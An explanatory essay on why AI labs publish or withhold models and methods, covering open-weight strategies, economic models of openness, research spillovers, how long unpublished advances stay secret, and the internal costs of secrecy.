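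None of this measures what Meta gained in return. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that Meta might spend $100 billion or more on AI over time, so if outsiders found a way to run models 10% more cheaply, Meta would save billions. His argument is sound but incomplete. Software for running Llama efficiently is also useful for Meta's other models, and Meta can use it in services with billions of users. But outsiders would have written much of that software for another open model if Llama had not existed.

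Outside improvements to weights also reach the original lab less directly than improvements to code. When a chip maker improves PyTorch, everyone gets the change in the next version. But a law firm that adapts Llama to contracts produces a separate model and leaves the original unchanged. Meta gains only if the firm publishes its technique or data and Meta's researchers find a use for it in the next Llama. Meta has since turned towards closed models, so it must not have considered such improvements indispensable.

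### DeepSeek and Qwen

DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Within two weeks, Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 to their own cloud customers. DeepSeek earned nothing from those customers, but it became famous at almost no expense.

Alibaba has a more conventional reason to open its Qwen models. It owns China's largest cloud business, and companies that adapt Qwen can rent the computers they need to run it from Alibaba. When it released Qwen3 in April 2025, Alibaba said that developers had made more than 100,000 models from the Qwen family. By that autumn its cloud revenue was growing by about a third a year, but demand for AI was growing everywhere, and nobody has measured how much of Alibaba's growth came from giving Qwen away.

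Open weights also reassure customers who worry about losing access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which took both offline worldwide for 18 days. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that this helped Chinese developers, whose open-weight models were close in ability and much cheaper. The institute campaigns against such restrictions and offers no figures to show the effect, but its argument is plausible because nobody can switch off a model that customers run on their own machines.

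Chinese labs have another reason to want outside help, because US export controls also limit their access to Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek's decision to publish code for running its models on Huawei's chips therefore looks sensible. If outsiders improve the code, DeepSeek gets more out of the chips it can buy, and if more companies use Huawei's chips, Huawei can afford to develop better ones. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* describes such openness as a way for AI firms to outsource some of their work while competing for technological leadership.

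### When opening a model pays

Habibi's paper also contains an economic model of the choice. It assumes many possible applications of language models, and one large firm that owns a fraction *m* of them. An application that uses a model of quality *q* with computing power *k* earns

profit = *e*^(−γ*x*) (*qk*)^α − *k* − *P*

where *x* measures how poorly the application suits language models, *P* is the price of access, and γ and α are constants. The firm has a better model than the best open one. It can keep the model closed and charge outsiders for access, or open it for good and charge nothing.

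Using a model also improves it. If the firm's applications use computing power *K*₁ and everyone else's use *K*₂, the quality in the next period is

closed: *q*′ = *q* + ψ*K*₁

open: *q*′ = *q* + ψ*K*₁ + φ*K*₂

Here ψ is the rate at which the firm's own use improves the model, and φ is the rate at which outsiders' use improves it. If the firm opens the model, it gains φ*K*₂ in quality, which raises the profits of its own applications, but it loses the income from selling access.

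A firm with a small lead over the best open model should open its own, because outsiders won't pay much for a slight advantage. Once the lead is large enough, the firm should stay closed. The incentive to open also depends on how many of the model's applications the firm owns. A firm with few applications gains little from a better model, and one that owns nearly all of them has few outsiders left to help it, so firms in between have the strongest reason to open. Language models have so many uses that even the largest technology companies own only a modest share of them, which is why Habibi thinks some of these companies gain from openness.

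His data are broadly consistent with this. Among 86 models, each additional 10 points of lead over the best open model on a 100-point knowledge test was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance that the developer would open its model. For a given lead, Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely than other companies to open a model. The table compares the prediction with what some leading developers have done.

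| Developer | Position | What we would expect from Habibi's model | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Many products of its own, little income from selling access | Open while its lead is small | Opened Llama, later turned towards closed models |
| Google | Many products, also sells access | Open weaker models, keep the best | The same |
| Alibaba | Many products, also sells access and computing | Open weaker models, keep the best | Opened most Qwen models, kept Qwen3-Max closed |
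| OpenAI and Anthropic | Live mainly on selling access and subscriptions | Stay closed when ahead | Closed their best models; OpenAI released two weaker ones in 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Few other products, sells access | Stay closed unless barely ahead | Opened its best models |

DeepSeek fits poorly with Habibi's assumption that a firm earns nothing from access once it opens a model. Most customers don't own enough chips to run a very large model, so they must pay somebody to do it. In March 2025 DeepSeek calculated that a day's traffic would bring in about $562,000 at full prices, against $87,000 for renting the chips. Its real income was much lower, because it gave its app away and discounted some of its services. Even so, a lab can evidently sell access to a model that anyone may copy if it runs the model more cheaply than others can, which is also a reason for DeepSeek to keep parts of its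 online service private.

The choice is also less all-or-nothing in practice than in Habibi's model. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats openness as a degree that developers adjust to compete. This fits Google and Alibaba better, since both release some models openly and keep others closed.

For a frontier lab, the most serious omission in Habibi's model is that the firm competes only with the open alternative. OpenAI and Anthropic compete mainly with other closed labs, which could study an open model, adopt its best features and keep their own improvements secret. That possibility strengthens the case for staying closed, especially for a lab that has no search engine or social network to support it.

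## How much do rivals gain from what a lab publishes?

In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) tried to measure how much a company loses when rivals use its published research. They collected about 800,000 scientific papers that American listed companies published between 1980 and 2015, and looked for patents that cited them. They counted a citation in the company's own patents as use of its own science, and a citation in another company's patent as use by a rival, weighted by how much the two companies sell the same kinds of product. A citation of a drug company's paper counted for much more if it came from another drug company than from a tyre maker.

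Patent citations are an imperfect record of who learned from whom, but they agree fairly well with research managers' own accounts. In a 1994 survey, managers at companies whose patents cited more corporate papers also gave other companies' research more credit for their recent projects.

Most of the companies that used a paper posed little threat to its publisher. Companies with any cited papers received an average of 8.6 citations a year from other companies' patents, but only 3.1 when each citation was weighted by how closely the citing company competed with the publisher. Use by close competitors, though, seems to have hurt the publisher. Arora and colleagues found that the stock market valued a company's research more highly when its own patents drew on it, and less highly when rivals' patents did. Companies also went on to publish more when their own patents used their research and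 less when rivals' patents did.

A promising field attracts a company and its rivals at the same time, which can hide the harm that rivals do by using the company's research. Arora and colleagues therefore also used research tax credits, which vary between American states. When a credit makes research cheaper for rivals, they patent more and cite more papers, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the company's science. The estimated harm was larger with this method, and a doubling of rivals' use was associated with roughly 10% fewer papers from the company in later years. Arora and colleagues still do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

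They also calculated that it takes 0.63 citations from a company's own patents to offset the market value lost to one citation by a rival, though without their rounding the figure is nearer 0.5. That is for a rival of average closeness (0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1). For a rival that sells exactly the same things, the same formula gives about 1.6. OpenAI and Anthropic are much closer to that case than to the average. The estimates behind these figures are only just distinguishable from zero, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

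Companies seem to have gained a good deal from reading rivals' papers. Companies that cited rivals' papers more often in their patents also produced more patents for a given amount of research spending, and this link was about twice as strong as it was for citing their own papers. A company's market value was also higher when its competitors had published more and lower when they had patented more, as we would expect if papers are free to use and patents aren't.

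In these data, a company's most valuable papers were also useful to other companies, which makes selective revealing harder. Papers that the company's own patents cited received an average of 1.1 citations from other companies, compared with 0.1 for papers it had not used.

Arora and colleagues use papers to measure how much research a company does, so they can't tell a company that stopped doing research from one that continued but stopped publishing. An AI lab worried about its rivals can keep doing research and keep its findings secret. Patents would reduce the need for secrecy, and in *(When) Does Patent Protection Spur Cumulative Research Within Firms?*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2021) found that companies did less further research on a finding after its patent protection weakened.

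### The transformer

Before 2017, the best language programs were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. This made them slow to train, because a computer had to finish each word before starting the next. The transformer relates every word directly to every other word and processes them all at once. In USC Viterbi's *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT* (2023), Niki Parmar, one of the transformer's eight inventors, named these as its two important features. Google published the full method in June 2017, along with the code for training it. As Advisor Perspectives (2023) points out, this was not unusual for a technology company.

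OpenAI was well prepared to use Google's transformer paper. Two months earlier, it had reported that a recurrent network trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews had learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones. A transformer could learn from much more text than a recurrent network in the same time. OpenAI published GPT-1, its first transformer language model, in June 2018. The blog post *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 2* describes it as a polished combination of ideas from two earlier papers. One of GPT-1's authors, Ilya Sutskever, had earlier worked on translation networks at Google. Thousands of other companies could have read the transformer paper, but very few had the absorptive capacity to do much with it.

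The paper was also far from enough to produce ChatGPT, which appeared more than five years later, in November 2022. OpenAI needed a great deal of computing power, which Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 helped to buy. OpenAI also needed the scaling laws to decide how to use that power, and a way to train models on human ratings of their answers. USC Viterbi also credits open-source software that spreads training across many machines.

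Google also benefited from the transformer, using it in Translate and Search, according to *Transformers the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution*. Its 2018 model BERT got the best results on many language tests and soon improved Search, according to TechSpot. But Google would have had these gains even if it had kept the design to itself. Publishing let Google benefit from other people's work on transformers, including OpenAI's discovery of how they improve with size, and from a generation of engineers and chip designers who specialised in them. These benefits were probably large, but every competitor received them too.

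Some of the authors who left Google became its competitors. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI. Noam Shazeer started the chatbot company Character.AI, and Google later paid more than $2 billion to bring him and part of his team back. In June 2026 he left again to join OpenAI, and Nvidia hired the team that Ashish Vaswani had built at Essential AI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Axios notes that such researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience running enormous experiments, as well as the technical knowledge found in papers and code. OpenAI got the design for free in 2017, but it had to hire people like Kaiser and Shazeer to get their judgement and experience.

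Nobody has estimated how much later rivals would have had the transformer if Google had kept it secret, so any figure is conjecture. Most of the ingredients were already public. *Pandemonium* explains that a 2014 translation paper had introduced attention, the mechanism that lets a network look back at the relevant words, and *LLM History Series* lists several 2016 papers that applied attention within a single sentence. The missing step was to drop the recurrent network. Many groups wanted faster training, so one would probably have tried this within a year or two. If none had, Gomez or another author would have taken the idea with them when they left Google. A delay of one to three years seems a reasonable guess.

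The delay to ChatGPT might have been shorter than that, since OpenAI could have used the time to collect chips and data. It is also unclear whether Google would have used a longer lead well. It announced a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not offer the public a rival to ChatGPT until 2023. The paper helped OpenAI catch up, but Google's caution about products probably contributed as much to the loss of its lead.

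### DeepSeek's methods

Small labs also publish ideas that larger ones can use. In 2024 DeepSeek described two methods that other developers quickly adopted. One of them, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. When a transformer generates text, it stores a set of numbers for every earlier word so that it can refer back to them, and in a long text these numbers can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek's models store a compressed version and are trained to work from it.

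The other method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), trains a model by trial and error. The usual approach needed a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer should score. With GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the software compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct and score 1, while the other six score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is 0.43.

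correct answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.7

wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 = −0.6

Training then makes answers like the correct ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. The lab saves the cost of running the second model.

Alibaba used DeepSeek's GRPO for its Qwen2.5-Math models within months, and the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, adopted it for its open models. Moonshot, a Chinese competitor, built DeepSeek's compressed attention into Kimi K2 in 2025, and Mistral followed with Mistral Large 3. DeepSeek also benefited in 2025, when Alibaba published a successor to GRPO and explained why the original could become unstable when training very large models.

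We know about these adopters because they publish their methods too. OpenAI and Anthropic don't say how their best models handle memory or learn from trial and error. They may be using DeepSeek's ideas, or they may have had better ones first, so DeepSeek can't tell how much it has helped them.

### When the rival has ten times the computing power

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether labs with little computing power can catch up by copying. The research group reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Copying closes this gap only if it helps the smaller lab more than the larger one. Epoch AI doubts that it does, because large labs also read the literature and can copy open models especially easily. Some methods, including the transformer, also save more computing power in larger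 training runs, which favours the labs with the most chips.

A lab that knows a rival's method still needs computing power to use it. If MiniMax understood a rival's new technique on the day it came out, it would still have to train a new model, which might take three months, and the rival would keep making progress in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. If they could learn everything they needed from papers, they could skip most of those experiments. Epoch AI concludes that small labs probably can't make up a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, though it calls its evidence limited and says a big breakthrough might change this. It thinks small labs gain more by training on the answers of a rival's model, which they can do even if the rival publishes no research.

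The argument works well for an idea from a university, because every lab can start using it at the same time. But a lab that publishes its own idea was already using it. Suppose a method doubles what a lab gets out of each chip, and its rival hasn't found the method independently. The table shows each side's effective computing power.

| Computing power before the method (publisher, rival) | Publisher keeps the method secret | Publisher reveals it |
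|---|---|---|
| 100, 10 | 200 to 10, a ratio of 20 | 200 to 20, a ratio of 10 |
| 100, 100 | 200 to 100, a ratio of 2 | 200 to 200, a ratio of 1 |
| 10, 100 | 20 to 100, a ratio of 0.2 | 20 to 200, a ratio of 0.1 |

Publishing halves the lab's position relative to its rival in every case. A lab with ten times the rival's chips is still far ahead afterward. A lab whose rival is equally equipped loses its whole advantage, and this is the usual situation at the frontier, so Epoch AI's reasoning should reassure Google about MiniMax but not about OpenAI. When a small lab publishes, a rival with ten times its chips gains ten times as much as it does in absolute terms. DeepSeek may not mind if it thinks the larger labs already know most of what it publishes, since it would then be giving away very little.

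The calculation assumes that a rival copies the method perfectly and immediately, so it overstates the harm to the publisher. Most companies lack the specialists, the chips or the experience with large training runs to test whether the method works at the scale they need. Other frontier labs have all three, and they are the rivals a frontier lab has most reason to worry about.

### Publishing to block a patent

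A company that is behind in a patent race can publish its results to keep the leader from patenting them. If it kept them secret, a competitor who made the same discovery might patent it and demand licence fees.

Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *Strategic Scientific Disclosure*, used a change in American law to test whether companies do this. The United States used to give a patent to whoever could prove they had made the invention first, even with only a laboratory notebook as proof. For applications from 16 March 2013 onwards, it gives the patent to the first inventor to file. Under the old rule, a paper could block the leader's patent only if it came out before the leader's discovery. Under the new rule, a paper can block the patent until the leader files, so a company that is behind has longer to publish one.

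Valentine and colleagues compared 821 companies' papers from 2008 to 2010 with those from 2013 to 2015. They treated a company as lagging in a technology if that technology made up an unusually small share of its patents compared with other companies active in the field. IBM lagged in aircraft, for example, which accounted for 0.004% of its patents, against 9.4% of Boeing's. In the later period, companies published about 2.5% more in fields related to their lagging technologies than in fields related to their other technologies. Their competitors also had more patent applications in the lagging technologies rejected because the invention was not new or was obvious.

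The effect is small. The average company in the study published 38 papers a year, so even if all of them had been in lagging areas, 2.5% would be about one extra paper. Companies also filed fewer patents in those areas, which suggests that they published more because they had less reason to stop scientists from writing about work they had given up on patenting, not because they wanted to block rivals. Blocking fits the rise in rejections better, but Valentine and colleagues did not trace the rejections to particular papers. The reform also did not make companies more open in general. *The Impact of the Leahy-Smith America Invents Act on Firms’ R&D Disclosure* (2020) reports that innovative companies cut back what they wrote about their research more than other companies did.

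A paper written to block a patent also informs rivals. In a survey that Valentine and colleagues cite, 62% of scientists in American industrial laboratories called publications an important source of information about competitors' research, compared with 49% for patents. An AI lab that published for this reason would gain very little in return, because patents on training methods are hard to enforce. Google obtained an American patent on the transformer in 2019, and its competitors have kept building transformers.

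Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, model a leader that tries to deter a follower by announcing a pending patent without technical details. The announcement warns the follower that it might infringe the patent, but also reveals that the technology works. The warning matters more when the two companies' projects are quite different, so the follower may give up. When the projects are very similar, the follower tries harder because it has learned that the technology works. Their data on press releases fit this, since American companies announced pending patents more often where rivals' research was less alike. The frontier AI labs work on nearly the same problems and have little to fear from each other's patents, so when one of them announces a breakthrough, the others mostly learn that it can be done.

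## How long do unpublished advances stay secret, and what does secrecy cost?

A rival that learns something can be done will often work out the method for itself. Publishing the method then shortens the lab's lead only by the time the paper saves the rival. If the rival would need seven months without the paper and four with it, the lab loses three months of its lead. Nobody can observe both figures for the same advance, but several labs have announced what a method could do while keeping the method secret, and their rivals' progress gives a rough idea of how long a rival needs without the paper.

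### Two methods that outsiders worked out

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The company said it had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and that results improved with more training and more time spent reasoning on each answer. It published a few examples of the reasoning but not the details of its training method. It also hid the full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons, since rivals could have trained their own models on it.

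Ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1, DeepSeek previewed a similar model. Alibaba followed within days, and Google did so in December. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched the full version of o1 in mathematics and programming, along with its weights and a paper on the method. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of o1's core ideas. OpenAI also told the Financial Times that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on its models' answers. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately for R1, but the dispute makes this an imperfect test of how fast a rival can catch up on its own.

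When several labs have found the same advance, it stays secret only until one of them publishes it. OpenAI, for example, gained much less from its secrecy once DeepSeek had published a working method.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 was a similar case in biology. In November 2020 it won CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, by a wide margin. DeepMind described the system in a short talk and an abstract, but did not publish the full method and code until July 2021. By mid-June, less than seven months after the CASP result, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had posted a paper on RoseTTAFold, which used some of the ideas DeepMind had outlined and came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The laboratory did this with far less computing power than DeepMind.

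For a rough comparison, DeepMind described AlphaFold 3's method in detail in May 2024 but held back the code, and the start-up Chai Discovery released a model of similar accuracy four months later. Taken at face value, the two cases suggest that a detailed paper saved outsiders two or three months, but they involved different systems and teams, so the real saving could easily have been larger or smaller. Outsiders evidently need months to match a result even when they have the method.

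### How long leads last

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

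Open-weight models trail the leading models by several months. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the leading model's. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which is a little over six months of progress, since leading models have gained about 15 points a year since April 2024. Epoch AI thinks the real gap may be larger, because open-weight models do worse on private tests and closed labs do not always release their best models.

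All these figures are measured from a model's release, but the lab had the model earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q*, which Reuters later identified as the forerunner of o1. DeepMind was using AlphaFold 2 to make its contest predictions in the summer of 2020.

| Advance | Lab had it by | Announced | Outsiders came close | Months from announcement | Months from when the lab had it |
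|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Summer 2020 | November 2020 | June 2021 | 6 to 7 | about 11 |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2024 | 12 | 19 |
| o1 | November 2023, in an early form | September 2024 | November 2024 to January 2025 | 2 to 4 | 12 to 14 |

The last column is rough, particularly for o1, since Q* was probably far from a finished product. Still, in two of the three cases much of the head start came before the announcement, when outsiders had little reason to think there was anything to copy. A lab that wants to stay ahead may gain more from keeping a result quiet than from announcing it and withholding the method. But few companies can keep quiet for long about something they want to sell.

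These cases are also a biased sample. We know about them because the labs announced them and rivals caught up. A training method that only one lab has found won't appear in any such table, so the typical secret may last longer than the famous ones.

### Why a lead is not the life of a secret

A rival that learns a secret can still need years to use it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union first had to find uranium and build reactors, and it tested a close copy in August 1949.

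GPT-4's long lead was probably also due in large part to computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 26 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as Meta used for Llama 2 70B, the largest model Meta released that summer.

A secret can also become worthless before anyone discovers it. By December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 model scored higher than the original GPT-4 with roughly a sixth of the training computation. Other labs had probably found something better by then than whatever OpenAI had withheld about GPT-4's training.

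A lab may also lose its lead while its methods are still secret, because a competitor has more chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effects of methods and computing power in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* Using test scores and training computation for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they estimated how much of each model's score came from computation, progress shared by the whole field, its developer, and factors specific to the model.

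Mertens and colleagues found that Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of each unit of computation as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. Progress shared across developers raised output per unit of computation by a factor of 7.5 over the period. At the frontier, though, computation explained 80–90% of performance, and the top model of early 2025 used about 5,000 times as much computation as the top model of 2023. They conclude that companies' own techniques matter mainly for making smaller, cheaper models, and that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

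The study provides weaker evidence about the labs whose secrets matter most. Converting its estimates in the same way gives factors of about 10 for OpenAI, 9 for Anthropic and 13 for xAI. These are close together, as we would expect if the labs know much the same things or have different secrets of similar value. But none of the factors is clearly distinguishable from no advantage, and the computation figures for the largest closed models are outsiders' guesses. The study also leaves out reasoning models. A developer's advantage includes its data and engineering skill as well, so it could persist even if the developer published all its methods.

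We can at least estimate how much time a secret is worth. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, put the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year and the growth in training computation at about fivefold. Together these multiply a leading lab's effective computing power by about 15 a year. A secret that multiplies it by *M* is then worth

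months of lead = 12 × ln *M* / ln 15

A secret method that doubles what a lab gets from its chips gives it a lead of about three months, and one that adds 10% gives it less than two weeks. A lab would need several large secrets at once to stay a year ahead by secrecy alone. These estimates don't cover an idea that makes something possible for the first time, as o1's method arguably did.

### Knowledge that outsiders can't easily use

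Some know-how is of little use to a rival even if it leaks. In a June 2026 post, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. Using public results for 18 models, they found that changing this software could cut the cost of reaching a given score on one benchmark by a factor of about 100. On another benchmark, the same change helped some models and hurt others.

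Gundlach and colleagues speculate that a lab can train a model and its software together, as Anthropic could with Claude and its programming tool Claude Code, and gain an advantage that outsiders can't easily copy. They stress that they can't tell from their data whether Anthropic already benefits in this way. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally leaked the software behind Claude Code. If the speculation is right, rivals learned less from the leak than its size suggests, because they didn't have the model the software was made for. A lab with this advantage could publish such software without losing much of its lead.

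One lab's secrecy also slows other developers less than secrecy across the whole field would. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) models a developer whose budget stays fixed while leading labs triple their spending on computation every year. The small developer still advances at about 55% of the leaders' pace, because it benefits from better chips and from algorithms that spread through the field. With no algorithmic progress, either its own or from others, the same calculation would give about 13%. If only one lab stopped publishing, the small developer's pace would fall only slightly below 55%, because it could still learn from the other labs.

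Fogelson and colleagues also show that whether the gap closes can depend on how we measure it. On a test with a maximum score of 100%, the small developer eventually catches up because the leaders run out of room to improve. But if we measure the length of the tasks that models can complete, the leaders can keep pulling ahead indefinitely. So even if the lag stays at four months, the difference in what the models can do may be growing.

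### How ideas leave without a paper

The RAND report draws on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts, mostly in security, to consider what a lab would have to do to protect its algorithmic insights. A lab can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but an insight exists in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. The central idea of the transformer, for example, is simple enough to give away in a conversation at a party.

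Staff who change jobs are one of the main ways that secrets leak. A researcher who joins a competitor can leave every file behind and still remember which experiments failed, and may not realise that this counts as a trade secret. Google DeepMind has tried to slow these leaks. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of DeepMind's British staff had contracts barring them from working for a competitor for up to a year, while the company kept paying them. These contracts and DeepMind's six-month embargo on some papers suggest that it expects its know-how to stay valuable for roughly six months to a year.

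Talk is harder to control. The experts in RAND's study worried more about people than about hacking, especially employees who give something away in casual conversation or a conference talk. AI researchers come from a culture of open discussion and often can't tell which details their employer regards as sensitive. Companies now also have to worry about their own AI systems, since a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may reveal one team's methods to another that isn't supposed to see them.

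A product can also reveal an idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that outsiders easily notice an insight such as reasoning models, but may never see a subtle training trick. They say that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years, depending on how soon someone else makes the same discovery and how soon something better replaces it. Training tricks are therefore better candidates for secrecy than new kinds of product.

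An AI lab that suddenly stops publishing on a topic may show its competitors where to look. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a programme.

### What secrecy costs inside the lab

A lab that stops writing papers loses the benefits of publishing but saves the time spent writing them. Effectively protecting its advances is a greater burden, because the lab must also limit what its staff tell each other. Security specialists call this compartmentalisation, which means dividing the work into parts and letting people see only the parts they need.

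Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of security. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs and the highest to resist the best-equipped states. In their example, a researcher choosing training data wants to know how her choice affects another team's secret training recipe. With no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel. At the second level, her manager asks the other team, which sends a summary. At the third, someone with access to the recipe prepares a version that reveals none of its techniques, and the system logs the transfer.

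At the fourth level, two people must approve the transfer, and the lab marks her copy so that it can trace a leak. At the fifth, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrative office, two people on the other side write the summary, a security officer checks it, and someone brings it to her on a storage device. Staff at this level can't work remotely, face travel restrictions, and may have to live on site.

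The first two levels of protection are little burden, and the third begins to get in the way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two to change how a lab works, and say some measures may need government help. The experts largely agreed that strong protection against a capable state would be necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth it. The report doesn't estimate how much research would slow down. Only one of the 20 experts specialised in AI research.

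If strict compartments slowed a lab by 10%, it would lose 1.2 months of progress a year. The lab might still gain overall if the compartments protected a method that doubled the value of its chips, worth about three months, provided that its rivals would otherwise have got the method and didn't find it on their own. At a slowdown of 25%, the lab would lose three months a year, which would cancel the gain. The slowdown could also grow as AI agents do more of the research, because the most useful agents are probably those that can read everything in the company, and compartments would prevent that.

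### The Manhattan Project

The best-known argument about compartmentalizing research comes from the American atomic bomb project. The physicist Leo Szilard supported some secrecy. In 1939 he began urging fellow physicists to keep their fission research out of the journals, and in 1940 he held back his own findings on graphite, which later made the first reactor possible. German physicists measured impure graphite, thought it unsuitable and relied on scarce heavy water, though historians disagree about how much this mattered.

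Szilard objected to secrecy between the Manhattan Project's own scientists. He told Congress after the war that restricting what they could share with each other had kept them from seeing that they could make enough uranium-235 for a bomb, and had delayed the project by about 18 months.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the opposite. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he called compartmentalisation the heart of security and claimed it also "greatly improved over-all efficiency by making our people stick to their knitting". Both men had a personal stake in the argument, and neither could know how the project would have gone under the other's rules. Groves had a point about a workforce of more than 100,000, most of whom were building or running factories and had no use for bomb physics. But Szilard was complaining about the few people who had to combine ideas from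 different fields, and AI researchers are more like that group.

Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, was a partial exception. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that they talk freely among themselves, and held a weekly colloquium despite Groves's misgivings. Richard Feynman, who led a group there that did calculations on punched-card machines, later said that his young technicians solved three problems in the nine months before he got permission to tell them what the calculations were for, and nine in the three months after. He also credited them with inventing better ways to do the work, so we can't attribute the whole ninefold gain to their new sense of purpose, and he may have embellished the story. But people who don't know what their work is for are less likely to find a better way of doing it.

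World War II also gave economists something closer to an experiment. The US patent office ordered the inventors behind more than 11,000 patent applications to keep their inventions secret, then lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Daniel Gross, 2023) found that the orders apparently kept sensitive technology out of public view, but also reduced follow-on invention and made it harder to turn the inventions into products. Companies moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. This is good evidence that secrecy has lasting costs. However, an AI lab that keeps its methods secret can still sell what it makes with them, so the loss of follow-on invention is the cost most likely to apply to it.

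### A research institute that stopped publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, announced in November 2018 that it would keep most new results private unless someone made a specific case for releasing them. MIRI feared that its work might help others build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. It also wanted its researchers to follow ideas without worrying about whether each one was fit to publish, and to spend less time explaining their work to outsiders. Its director, Nate Soares, accepted that the policy had drawbacks.

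Two years later he wrote that the research had largely failed. Neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. By early 2024 MIRI had put policy work and public communication ahead of research.

Blaming the policy for this would be unfair, because the problem was very hard and other researchers who published everything did not solve it either. But because the work stayed private, outsiders had little chance to point out a flaw or suggest a better approach. They also can't judge whether MIRI gave up at the right time, or whether its results were dangerous enough to keep secret.

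## What happened to AI labs that changed how much they publish?

Outsiders can't compare MIRI's research before and after 2018, because most of its later work stayed private. The big AI labs are easier to follow, since they sell models that anyone can test. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all changed how much they publish, and Chinese labs have moved in both directions. These changes are the nearest thing in AI to an experiment with publishing, but they fall well short of one because each lab chose when to change, usually because of how it was doing at the time.

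### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents with the world. It was free to do so because it owed nobody a financial return and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion it had been promised in the next few years. When it had about 60 full-time staff, OpenAI still described itself as a lab that published at the top conferences and released free software tools.

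OpenAI was more guarded about publishing in its 2018 Charter. It said it published most of its AI research, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future and to make sharing safety, policy and standards research more important. The Charter gave no commercial reason for publishing less.

OpenAI then became less open in stages. In February 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November. In 2020, when it already had a for-profit arm, it published a detailed paper on GPT-3 but kept the weights and sold access to the model. In March 2023 it withheld GPT-4's method as well. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was to keep competitors from copying its work quickly. He expected safety to become an important reason later, as models grew more capable of harm. Asked about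 OpenAI's earlier openness, he told The Verge, "Flat out, we were wrong," in an answer that Boucher reproduces on his blog.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before it published a report on it that left out the method. It took the lead while it was still describing much of its work in detail, including, in March 2022, how it trained models on human ratings of their answers. Secrecy can therefore explain at most why GPT-4 stayed ahead for a year, and that also owed a good deal to computing power.

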